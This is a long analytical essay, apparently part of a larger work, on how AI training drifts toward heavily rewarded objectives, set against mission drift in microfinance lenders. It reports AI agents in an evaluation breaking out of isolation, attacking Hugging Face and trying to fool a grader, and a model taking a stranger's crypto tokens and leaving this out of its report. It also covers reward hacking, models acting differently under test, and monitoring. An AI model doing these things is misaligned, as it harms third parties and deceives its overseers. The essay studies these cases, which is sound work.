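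OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause. It never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

This is fairly strong evidence that a reward meant for one setting can affect others and that removing it may not undo the effect, but it isn't evidence that performance on a competing objective declined. A chatbot can explain a tax form correctly, briefly and safely while comparing the form to a goblin, and OpenAI reports no decline in any of those qualities. It contrasts the habit with faults that show up as a sharp drop in a test score. The habit may have spread so easily because it barely reduced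 the model's other rewards.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own with tools such as a command line. In one test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve hidden text as proof.

In an evaluation, OpenAI intended AI agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the main model involved was an internal one that the company never planned to release. The incident was therefore not a failure of a product in use. Because an evaluation measures a model without training it, any influence of rewards must have come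 from earlier training.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary with the same title that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

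METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
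| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, but the interest in the scoring program fits their other findings. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without exploiting the flaw. They had also read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they obtained the text, so many of them looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

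### Why the restrictions failed

One possible explanation is that earlier training had rewarded finishing tasks more than staying within limits. OpenAI's technical report gives some direct evidence. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test setup to copy the original and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behavior. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common as training went on.

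Tasks that no agent can solve honestly make this worse. Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds by cheating and the other seven fail. Under GRPO, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 2.65. If five of the other seven had succeeded honestly, it would get only 0.58. OpenAI says technical faults and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

The July test had the same weakness. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

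The scoring didn't discourage cheating either. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behavior, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian news report that draws on *Fortune*. Under such a rule, any chance of cheating successfully makes it worth trying. If success earns 1 point and an agent has a chance $q$ of getting away with it, cheating stops paying only when the penalty for getting caught is more than

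$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

At a 10% chance, a penalty of 0.12 points would be enough. At 50%, it would have to be more than 1 point.

But a simple drive for task reward doesn't explain everything the agents did. METR describes agents that gathered information for the others by risking or deliberately ending their own attempts. Some had already concluded that their chances of success were close to zero, so they may have had little to lose. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

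A second possibility is that the restrictions were missing or too weak. OpenAI had run the test with short, generic instructions and without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving models the instructions and surrounding software from those products could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100.

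This is the closest the case comes to a controlled comparison. The instructions and the software changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Still, if training had removed the models' ability to respect limits, these changes should have made much less difference.

METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often described their behavior as unintended, so they did not simply misunderstand what OpenAI wanted. It found no agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and one agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. A few agents refused to take part, but ethical concerns rarely had much effect on what agents did.

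Sometimes an agent decides that a limit doesn't matter in a particular case. Kiến Thức's *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, a Vietnamese article based on an OpenAI report, describes a research model that needed cryptocurrency for a software test in June 2026. The model reasoned that the tokens in a stranger's wallet had no real value and used them, although the task hadn't given it permission to use the wallet. It left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident only on September 25, so a low count of known violations may partly reflect a lack of checking.

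Instructions can also lead agents to misbehave. In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents to obtain official answers to math problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the math test involved. Trajectory Labs named the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm which models took part, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of other reporting. If the summary is accurate, giving agents an impossible request and telling them to persist can be enough to send them well outside their task.

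A third explanation, poor generalization, best accounts for the cooperation. OpenAI trains models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that some of them carried this habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. In the training run it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then took another agent's message, "GO," as permission and went ahead.

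Safety training may generalize badly too. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects a link to training that teaches models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but it is "uncertain," according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. If OpenAI's suspicion is right, greater reward for finishing tasks did not cause the behavior.

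In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for taking known shortcuts, and the model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations. Financiarul reports that in one cybersecurity exercise, the model attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers. Training that rewards shortcuts can therefore lead an agent to carry out attacks that were never rewarded themselves.

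The behavior is also not specific to OpenAI's training. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK safety evaluation had found that agents from both companies had taken unauthorized actions online.

All three explanations probably contributed to the Hugging Face incident. The best-documented training failure is that some tasks rewarded agents for breaking limits. OpenAI doesn't say whether those tasks had too small a penalty for doing so or none at all. It now plans to use more graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, which suggests that many tasks lacked them. If so, the incident looks more like the problem Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyzed, in which the reward omits something people care about, than like a strong objective outweighing a weak one.

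OpenAI also plans to reward agents for recognizing broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This could remove much of the incentive to cheat, but a poorly designed version would create a new easy objective. If an agent earns 0.2 points for stopping and 1 point for solving a task, and has a 5% chance of solving it honestly, it scores higher on average by giving up, even though the task is possible. The grader must therefore distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones.

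No results from these new rewards are available yet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1 without access to the live internet. That should protect other organizations, but it will also make the rewards harder to judge, because a drop in attacks on them could mean that the agents have learned to respect limits or only that they have fewer opportunities to break them.

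### Gaps in the evidence

Nearly everything known about the training behind these cases comes from OpenAI. METR independently investigated how the agents behaved in July, but not the training that preceded it. Its findings about that behavior are also limited, because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact material it hadn't made public. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

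Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes OpenAI's technical report for including essentially none of the models' own reasoning. Better evidence may come from four outside organizations that have since signed agreements with OpenAI. One of them, METR, will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

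None of the three cases has a proper control group. The GPT-4o update made several changes at once. The Hugging Face incident involved impossible tasks, very long attempts, weak instructions and a shared message board, a combination OpenAI calls rare. The comparisons in the goblin case are more informative, but nobody retrained the same model without the Nerdy reward.

The available counts don't provide a failure rate either. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes 80 incidents as losses of control. Singh writes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Neither number comes with a count of the runs in which agents stayed within their limits.

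Successful training is even harder to see, because a developer has no reason to publish an investigation of a model that learns to be correct, helpful and safe at the same time. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account of sycophancy explains what went wrong in only one of them. A company could publish the same three accounts whether 1% or 50% of its training runs went badly.

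## Evidence from organizations with two missions

Researchers have compared hundreds of organizations that pursue both profit and a social mission. Unlike OpenAI's accounts of three failures, their samples include organizations that never failed publicly, so they can study how common drift is. Most of this research concerns microfinance, which is making very small loans to people without access to ordinary banks. Many microfinance lenders began as charities, but some of the largest have become companies with shareholders since 1992, when the Bolivian charity PRODEM turned its lending into a bank called BancoSol.

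### Why the commercial side may win

Lending to very poor people is expensive because a small loan takes about as much work as a large one. Suppose each loan costs $20 to arrange and earns 30% interest. A $100 loan then makes a profit of $10, and a $500 loan makes $130. The easiest way to earn more is to find customers who want larger loans, and they are usually less poor.

Many microfinance lenders need the income. *Microfinance mission drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) cites a survey of 704 lenders in which 41% depended on donors to keep operating. Income decides whether a lender survives, and it is easier to measure than social benefit, which may still be in dispute after years of lending. *From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) mentions six experimental studies that found only a limited effect on poverty in the short to medium term.

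The commercial goal also has more powerful defenders. Shareholders can replace a manager, whereas a poor borrower can do little more than complain or leave. D'Espallier and colleagues describe research on Bolivian lenders that had never had owners before and suddenly came under pressure from them. Large sums can be at stake, as when the Mexican lender Compartamos first sold shares to the public and a handful of people made $450 million.

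### Paying for the task that is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out what happens when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. Their leading example is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Critics of such pay expect teachers to neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

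Suppose a loan officer divides her day between selling new loans, which her employer can measure, and advising borrowers in difficulty, which it can't. On a fixed salary she willingly spends four hours on each. A bonus for selling makes her work longer, but every extra hour of selling tires her enough that she gives half an hour less advice. To the lender, an hour of selling is worth $30 and an hour of advice $60. Say a bonus of $30 an hour is enough to double her selling time:

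| Pay | Selling | Advice | Value to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 4 hours | 4 hours | $360 |
| Salary plus bonus | 8 hours | 2 hours | $360 |

The lender gains nothing from the bonus, and the officer will want more pay because she now works ten hours a day. The fixed salary is the better contract, even though the bonus exactly equaled the value of an hour of selling.

If the employer can measure selling without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus amounts to

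$$b = V_{\text{selling}} - k\,V_{\text{advice}}$$

where each $V$ is the value of an extra hour and $k$ is the number of hours of advice that each extra hour of selling displaces. Here $k$ is one half, so the best bonus is 30 − 30 = 0. If advice were worth $40 an hour, it would be $10. When the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If selling made advice easier, perhaps because the officer met struggling borrowers on her rounds, $k$ would be negative and the best bonus would be more than $30. The format rewards for the optimization and medical search models differed in much the same way.

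Something like collapse occurs in the model when the worker cares only about her total hours, not how she divides them. Any bonus for selling, however small, then makes her stop giving advice entirely. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in this case if the unmeasured task is essential. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder with such a bonus might stop paying attention to detail, which a homeowner can't easily measure. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

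Weak incentives work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model only because they assume that people will do some work without a bonus. They also consider dividing the tasks between different people, and find that it is best to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks in another.

Much of their evidence comes from comparing contracts. Fast-food franchisees, for example, keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. This fits the theory that employers avoid strong incentives where managers might neglect the long-term value of the business, but it doesn't show how either group divides its time.

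Another difficulty in applying the model to a whole organization is that an employer can stop paying a bonus for sales, but a lender can't choose to stop needing revenue. A donor who covers part of the lender's costs can reduce the pressure to earn it, as long as the donations continue.

### How often lenders drift

Mersland and Strøm studied 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agencies' data for 1998 to 2008. They treated a rising average loan size as the main sign of drift, reasoning that poorer people borrow less. They also checked whether lenders were moving away from rural customers, women, and loans to groups whose members vouch for each other.

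The study found no drift in the industry as a whole. The average loan, adjusted for differences in purchasing power, was smaller in 2007 than in 1999, and older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled over roughly the same period, so loans shrank considerably relative to income. Group and rural lending both increased. The only sign of drift was that lenders reported a weaker preference for female customers.

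Mersland and Strøm did find the pressure toward larger loans that critics of commercial microfinance describe. When a lender's profit per customer rose by one standard deviation, its average loan rose by about 0.54 standard deviations. The same rise in costs per customer went with an increase of 0.85 standard deviations. (They report increases of 54% and 85%, but they had standardized all the variables in that regression.) They conclude that the search for profit pushes lenders toward larger loans and that greater efficiency pushes them toward smaller ones.

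Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a larger loan brings in more profit and may cost more to manage. Mersland and Strøm tried to correct for this using data from earlier years and data on national economies, though they call the national data generally weak for the purpose. Their sample also includes only lenders that sought a rating, mostly to attract outside funding, and typically covers only about four years of each lender. They acknowledge that lenders with small loans may have entered the sample late, which would hide an increase in loan size at the others.

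D'Espallier and colleagues found a stronger commercial shift among 66 lenders that had changed from charities into shareholder-owned companies. The average loan rose from $566 before the change to $1,368 afterward, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. From the fifth to the seventh year after the change, the return on shareholders' equity was 16 to 32 percentage points higher than the researchers would have expected without it.

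Borrowers also seem to have benefited, as interest rates fell by 5.9 percentage points. D'Espallier and colleagues attribute 3.9 of these points to the conversion and the rest to a decline that was already under way. Average operating costs fell by more than nine percentage points, of which they attribute only 1.1 to the conversion. Larger loans may explain part of this fall, since a $20 cost is 20% of a $100 loan but only 4% of a $500 loan. Some of the increase in loan size, from $566 to $1,368, might also have happened without the conversion.

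The estimated effect of converting depends on a forecast, based on each lender's earlier years, of how it would have developed as a charity. Such a forecast can go badly wrong over seven years. For example, the model predicted that the lenders' funding costs would rise steeply. Actual costs stayed roughly level, so converting appears to have saved 4.4 percentage points. The lenders also chose to convert, and those already planning to make larger loans may have been more likely to do so.

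Three earlier studies that D'Espallier and colleagues review also found larger loans at converted lenders and signs that women made up a smaller share of their customers. Two of them compared converted lenders with similar charities, one using 25 pairs and the other 68.

These findings don't contradict Mersland and Strøm's. Most lenders never convert, so a shift among those that do could easily go undetected in an industry-wide average. That shift would still affect many people, because by 2010 converted lenders served almost a quarter of all microfinance borrowers.

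### What a larger average loan means

A rising average loan can also be good news for the poor. Imagine a lender with 100 poor customers who borrow $200 each. Its average loan could double in at least three ways:

| What the lender does | Poor customers it started with who remain | Other customers | Average loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lends $400 to each customer after they repay the first loan | 100 | 0 | $400 |
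| Adds 50 better-off customers who borrow $800 each | 100 | 50 | $400 |
| Replaces 50 poor customers with 25 who borrow $800 each | 50 | 25 | $400 |

Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On mission drift in microfinance institutions*, do not count a rise in average loan size as mission drift when it comes from progressive lending, which rewards customers for repaying by lending them more, or from cross-subsidization, in which profits from larger loans pay for small ones. Mersland and Strøm use a broader definition that counts a higher average as drift even if existing customers are borrowing more because they have succeeded.

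Loan size also depends on location. A lender in a region with few very poor people will make larger loans without having turned anyone away, so comparing loan sizes between Latin America and South Asia is misleading. Even within South Asia, loan size may be a poor indicator of a lender's purpose. Armendáriz and Szafarz point out that in 2007 the average loan was $188 at BRAC, a Bangladeshi organization that describes its mission as reducing poverty, and $199 at Spandana, an Indian company that aimed to be a leading financial service provider.

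Researchers have long struggled with this ambiguity. CGAP's *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001) asked whether regulated lenders in Latin America made much larger loans because of mission drift or because their customer base was maturing, and Mersland and Strøm report that it found no drift. Mersland, who worked on both of the larger studies described above, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the converted lenders might have moved upmarket, or that better funding might have let them offer the same customers more suitable loans.

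Mersland and Strøm suggest measuring the average loan to new customers, or the share of customers below a poverty line. The first would remove the effect of progressive lending. The second would be two thirds in both of the last two rows of the table, so to tell them apart a researcher would also need to know how many poor people the lender served before and after.

### Hiring, identity and governance

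Early commercial lenders could not recruit from an established profession. *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes the candidates as politically radical social workers who hadn't expected to work in a bank and bankers who hadn't expected to hold meetings in a crowded market. In *Building sustainable hybrid organizations*, Battilana and Dorado (2010) compared how two Bolivian lenders, BancoSol and Caja Los Andes, hired and trained staff. BancoSol recruited people with experience in one field or the other, and the two groups clashed. Los Andes mostly hired graduates with little work experience and taught them its own way of lending. Battilana and Dorado conclude that hiring and socialization, meaning how an organization teaches newcomers its values and methods, are crucial early on. However, the two lenders may have differed in many ways besides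 hiring. The study also asked what made such organizations sustainable, and a lender can run smoothly for years while gradually shifting to less poor customers.

Hiring matters in their account because it helps create a shared identity that balances the two missions. Without a shared identity, employees may identify with rival groups, and the stronger group may eventually impose its priorities. The main evidence for this claim is the same comparison of two lenders, which can't rule out the reverse explanation, that people share an identity more easily when the organization is already doing well. *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations* (Pinz, 2024) studied a larger group, but still only 14 nonprofit lenders in Peru and Bolivia, chosen as extreme cases. A stated identity may also have little effect on behavior. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao) gives the example of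 JetBlue, an airline that promised to bring "humanity back to air travel" while the public saw it as consistently mistreating passengers.

Governance could protect the weaker mission even when employees disagree about it. In *The Governance of Social Enterprises* (2014), Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair argue that social enterprises must answer for both social and commercial results, and to several groups whose interests may conflict. They give the governing board a central role in keeping both missions in view. The risk of mission drift depends partly on who the customers are. A microfinance lender earns its money from the people it means to help, whereas a charity shop sells to one group to pay for services to another, and could cut those services without losing sales. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether such boards prevent drift.

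The available evidence suggests that an organization's legal form isn't enough to protect its mission. An earlier comparison by Mersland and Strøm, cited by D'Espallier and colleagues, covered 132 charities and 68 shareholder-owned lenders, and found the charities no more socially oriented and no less commercial than the companies. Formal rules can also cause a kind of drift. In *Organizational hybridity and mission drift in innovation partnerships*, a study of publicly funded projects in Denmark, Vikkelsø, Skaarup and Sommerlund (2021) concluded that a poor match between a partnership's complexity and its degree of formality can make its mission narrower or less predictable than intended. Their evidence comes from nine case studies, and the partnerships were not businesses with a social purpose.

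### When changing course is useful

Most of this research treats drift as a failure. Grimes and colleagues define it more neutrally, as a gap outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they believe it stands for. This gap can make the organization look inauthentic, but it can also be a sign that the organization is responding to changes around it.

Grimes and colleagues' examples include Netflix, which began by distributing other companies' films and later made its own, and Google, which moved from organizing information into robotics and biotechnology. They argue that the public accepted each new activity as an extension of the old one. They say organizations can encourage this through "mission work," which means explaining a change or adjusting their activities to restore the fit between what they do and their mission. Grimes says in Cambridge Judge Business School's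 *Drifting effectively* (2019) that the study does not advocate drift for its own sake.

A microfinance lender may serve its original purpose better by moving away from its original activity. In most countries, only regulated institutions may accept savings, so a charity that becomes a bank can offer savings accounts as well as loans. D'Espallier and colleagues cite research showing that even people with very low incomes want to save and often have nowhere safe to keep their money.

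But Grimes and colleagues' theory mainly covers how a change affects the organization and its reputation. A lender could persuade donors that larger loans are a natural next step while poor borrowers lose access to credit. Facebook rewrote its mission statement after criticism of how it handled users' data, which brought its words closer to its actions without necessarily improving anyone's privacy. Whether a change is good adaptation depends on what happens to the people the organization was meant to serve, which is the result lenders find hardest to measure.

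### No law of collapse

Research on organizations suggests that paying more for a measurable task can reduce effort on another when the two compete, and that lenders tend to make larger loans after taking on shareholders. It doesn't show that organizations with two missions usually abandon the social one, and the largest study described here found no general drift away from it.

The true rate could be higher or lower than these studies suggest. Lenders that applied for ratings or survived long enough to convert may differ from those that failed early, and average loan size can miss real drift or suggest drift that hasn't occurred. The evidence that hiring and shared identity restrain drift is weaker still, because it comes largely from two Bolivian lenders. An argument that AI systems will collapse because they lack these restraints therefore relies on a comparison with organizations that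 don't normally collapse into a single mission and whose restraints have had little testing.

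## Whether AI training has counterparts to hiring, identity and governance

A microfinance lender and an AI system in training both serve several objectives and get more feedback on some than on others. According to the argument from organizations to AI, this pulls both toward the objectives with more feedback. Organizations supposedly resist this pull through hiring, identity and governance, and AI systems should drift further because they supposedly have no counterparts to these.

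This conclusion wouldn't follow even if all of that were true, because how far a system drifts depends on the strength of the pull as well as the restraints. A system with a weak pull and no restraints may drift less than one with a strong pull and good restraints.

### How similar the pressures are

An organization's objectives belong to different groups, each with some power of its own. At a lender that serves the poor, for example, shareholders want profit and borrowers want affordable loans. A language model's objectives are scores that one developer adds together. If the harmlessness score falls behind the others, the developer can immediately give it more weight, but the lender's managers can't decide how much investors care about the poor.

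The feedback is uneven in both cases, but in AI training an objective often stops providing feedback once it is met. A model that already keeps every answer within the length limit gets no further reward for brevity. Profit has no such ceiling, so a lender that earns more on $500 loans than on $100 loans can move on to $5,000 loans. Some AI rewards are more like profit and keep providing feedback. A chatbot's score can keep rising as it learns to exploit errors in the reward model, and the prediction reward in Wang's household simulation kept varying after the agent had stopped completing tasks.

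It is uncertain whether hiring and a shared identity restrain organizations, but the claim that AI training has no such restraints is easier to check.

### Choosing the data, the starting model and the version to keep

A lender that recruits people who already care about poor customers gets some of that care without paying extra for it. An AI developer does something similar when it chooses the starting model and the training examples, because these shape what the model tends to do before it receives any reward. OpenAI says it improved the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, through changes ranging from the mix of text in the first stage of training to the grading of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Because that claim covers many changes at once, we can't tell from it how much the choice of text contributed.

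Guan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence because its 100 example programs gave the model initial behavior for reinforcement learning to strengthen. But a model that starts well can still collapse under a bad reward, as Wang's household agents did at all three model sizes.

Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and choose which one to keep. Wang's 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 34.4% of the time at step 25 and never after step 85, so a developer who had kept the step-25 checkpoint would still have had a partly working agent. An employer can't restore a loan officer to an earlier state in this way.

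Picking a checkpoint helps only if the developer measures the neglected objective, and the chosen checkpoint's score can be too high. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 4.6 points above its true level on average. Testing it again on new questions would remove this bias.

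Compared with hiring a person, choosing a model mainly lacks durability. A person hired for her convictions may keep them for years under a pay scheme that works against them, whereas later training can change the same parameters that made the model a good choice.

### Penalties, character and written principles

A shared identity makes some choices feel out of place before anyone checks the rules. The reference-model penalty similarly discourages departures from established behavior, but it doesn't distinguish behavior worth keeping from behavior that isn't. It penalizes two changes equally if they move the model's probabilities equally far, even if one makes the model explain its refusals more clearly and the other makes it stop refusing at all. Developers may also set the penalty too low to have much effect, as Anthropic did in 2022.

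Character training comes closer to identity. The developer uses examples or rewards to teach traits, such as honesty, that should appear in every task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "Alignment Values Training," separate from the tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. The goblin case suggests that traits can spread beyond the setting in which a model learned them. The trait in that case was accidental, and the same process could spread a bad habit as easily as a good one.

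A written constitution can state which traits the developer wants. In Anthropic's original method, the chatbot learned from rewrites and judgments based on the principles, so the document worked more like a company's training manual than a conscience. The resulting chatbots were less harmful, which is reasonable evidence that written principles can change behavior when training applies them consistently.

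It is weaker evidence that a model will follow its principles under pressure. Some companies use a mission statement only to rule out options that plainly violate it, then take the most profitable of the rest. An AI agent could treat its principles the same way. OpenAI's research model, for instance, reasoned that the tokens in a stranger's wallet had no real value, and so treated an apparent theft as permissible. An agent's principles rule out very little if it can settle every unclear case in favor of finishing the task.

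An agent can also cause harm by misreading an instruction, even without an obvious incentive to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to automatic notifications as well and disabled security alerts.

### Whether framing can limit what a reward teaches

If identity matters in a model, the same reward might have different effects depending on how the model's instructions describe the rewarded behavior. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training found that describing this behavior differently changed how it generalized to other situations. Reward hacking means earning a reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

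A technique called inoculation prompting takes advantage of this. During training, the developer explicitly asks the model for the unwanted behavior, which can make the model less likely to show it later when nobody asks for it.

A simplified example shows how this could work. Imagine that a model acts like a careful character in 95% of its attempts and like a reckless one in the other 5%. It faces a task that it can't solve honestly, so only cheating earns a reward. Suppose training then reinforces each character in proportion to how often it succeeds:

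| Instruction during training | Careful character cheats | Reckless character cheats | Reckless share afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 2% | 80% | 68% |
| Cheating is allowed | 80% | 80% | 5% |

The figure in the first row comes from

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.68$$

Without permission, the reckless character makes only 5% of the attempts but does about two thirds of the cheating, so rewarding the cheating also reinforces everything else that character does. With permission, the careful character cheats as often as the reckless one, and the reward doesn't favor either. Similarly, a security consultant who breaks into an office at the owner's request doesn't become a burglar. A real network doesn't contain two separate characters, so the percentages mean little, but the example shows how a description could limit the side effects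 of a reward without reducing the rewarded behavior.

This approach has limits. The developer has to know that a task can be cheated before giving permission to cheat, and OpenAI has found it hard to ensure that all its training tasks work as intended. The goblin case also shows that behavior learned under one frame can spread beyond it, because the habit appeared in responses without the Nerdy instructions.

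A frame can also conceal a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies for emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that grows out of narrow training, can hide it so that it appears only when the context contains a trigger. Suppose a model cheats 80% of the time when a prompt resembles the one that permitted cheating in training, and 1% of the time otherwise. If one prompt in 100 contains the trigger, the overall rate is only about 1.8%. A developer who tested without the trigger would see a rate of 1% and might conclude that the remedy had worked.

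Describing a model's situation to it can probably limit what it learns from a reward, but the limit may hold only where the description still seems to apply. Testing the model under several descriptions, including ones close to the training instructions, would show whether the bad behavior is gone or still appears under certain prompts.

### Constraints, release tests and outside evaluators

A board member can defend an organization's weaker mission against the stronger one. The nearest counterpart in training is a separate reward model for the weaker objective, combined with a constraint. Safe RLHF raised the weight on harmlessness when the model's answers violated the harm constraint, and human raters found far fewer harmful answers afterward.

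But a good director can raise a problem that nobody put on the agenda, whereas a reward model scores only what it was trained to score. A constraint on the average can be met even when many individual answers are bad. Training also searches for whatever raises the score, including answers that exploit the scorer's mistakes, as if managers spent all their time looking for arguments that would fool one particular director.

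Release tests give people a chance to intervene. OpenAI describes collecting three kinds of evidence. Fixed tests check for known failures, such as evading restrictions or hiding obstacles from users. Monitoring shows what models do in training and real work, and during reinforcement learning it helps OpenAI decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. AI agents also act as auditors, repeatedly altering tasks to find conditions under which a model misbehaves. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

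Auditors are useful because ordinary testing usually misses rare failures. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 typical tasks has less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A service that handles a million such tasks a day would have about 100 cases in that time.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often a given model would misbehave.

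Outside evaluators depend less on the developer's judgment. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Gray Swan, a startup, compares models from different companies. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's results for reward hacking in 25 scenarios. The reward hacking rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

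Such a wide range suggests that a capable model can be trained without heavy reward hacking. It doesn't show that outside evaluation caused the low rates, since the companies also train their models differently. The evaluators' independence is also limited. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and controls their conclusions, but it has developed 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia, which makes some of the models it assesses. A bad score also puts pressure on a developer but doesn't block a release, whereas a board's vote could.

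### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because of its internal test results. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

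The same model was better at finishing demanding tasks without help and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Jain said the difficulty was in balancing the need to keep a model within its limits against the need to stop it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle.

Persistence improved while honesty and respect for limits got worse, as the drift argument predicts. Without knowing the rewards and the size of each change, nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether a stronger reward for persistence caused this.

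The previous update had the opposite result. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Its safety overview also claims a Pareto improvement, because GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. By the company's own measurements, adherence to limits improved with one model and declined with the next. That doesn't look like steady drift, and it suggests that the trade-off Jain described depends partly on how OpenAI trains each model.

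Governance outside the model stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests detected the decline, and people decided that it mattered more than the improvements. OpenAI announced the decision one day before its annual developer conference, when having a new model to show would have been especially useful. The GPT-4o update had reached the public because no test tracked sycophancy, whereas the tests of Astra covered the qualities that had declined. This is probably the most important difference between the cases.

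OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company had used AI agents to test the connections it had kept open, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months after shelving the earlier version.

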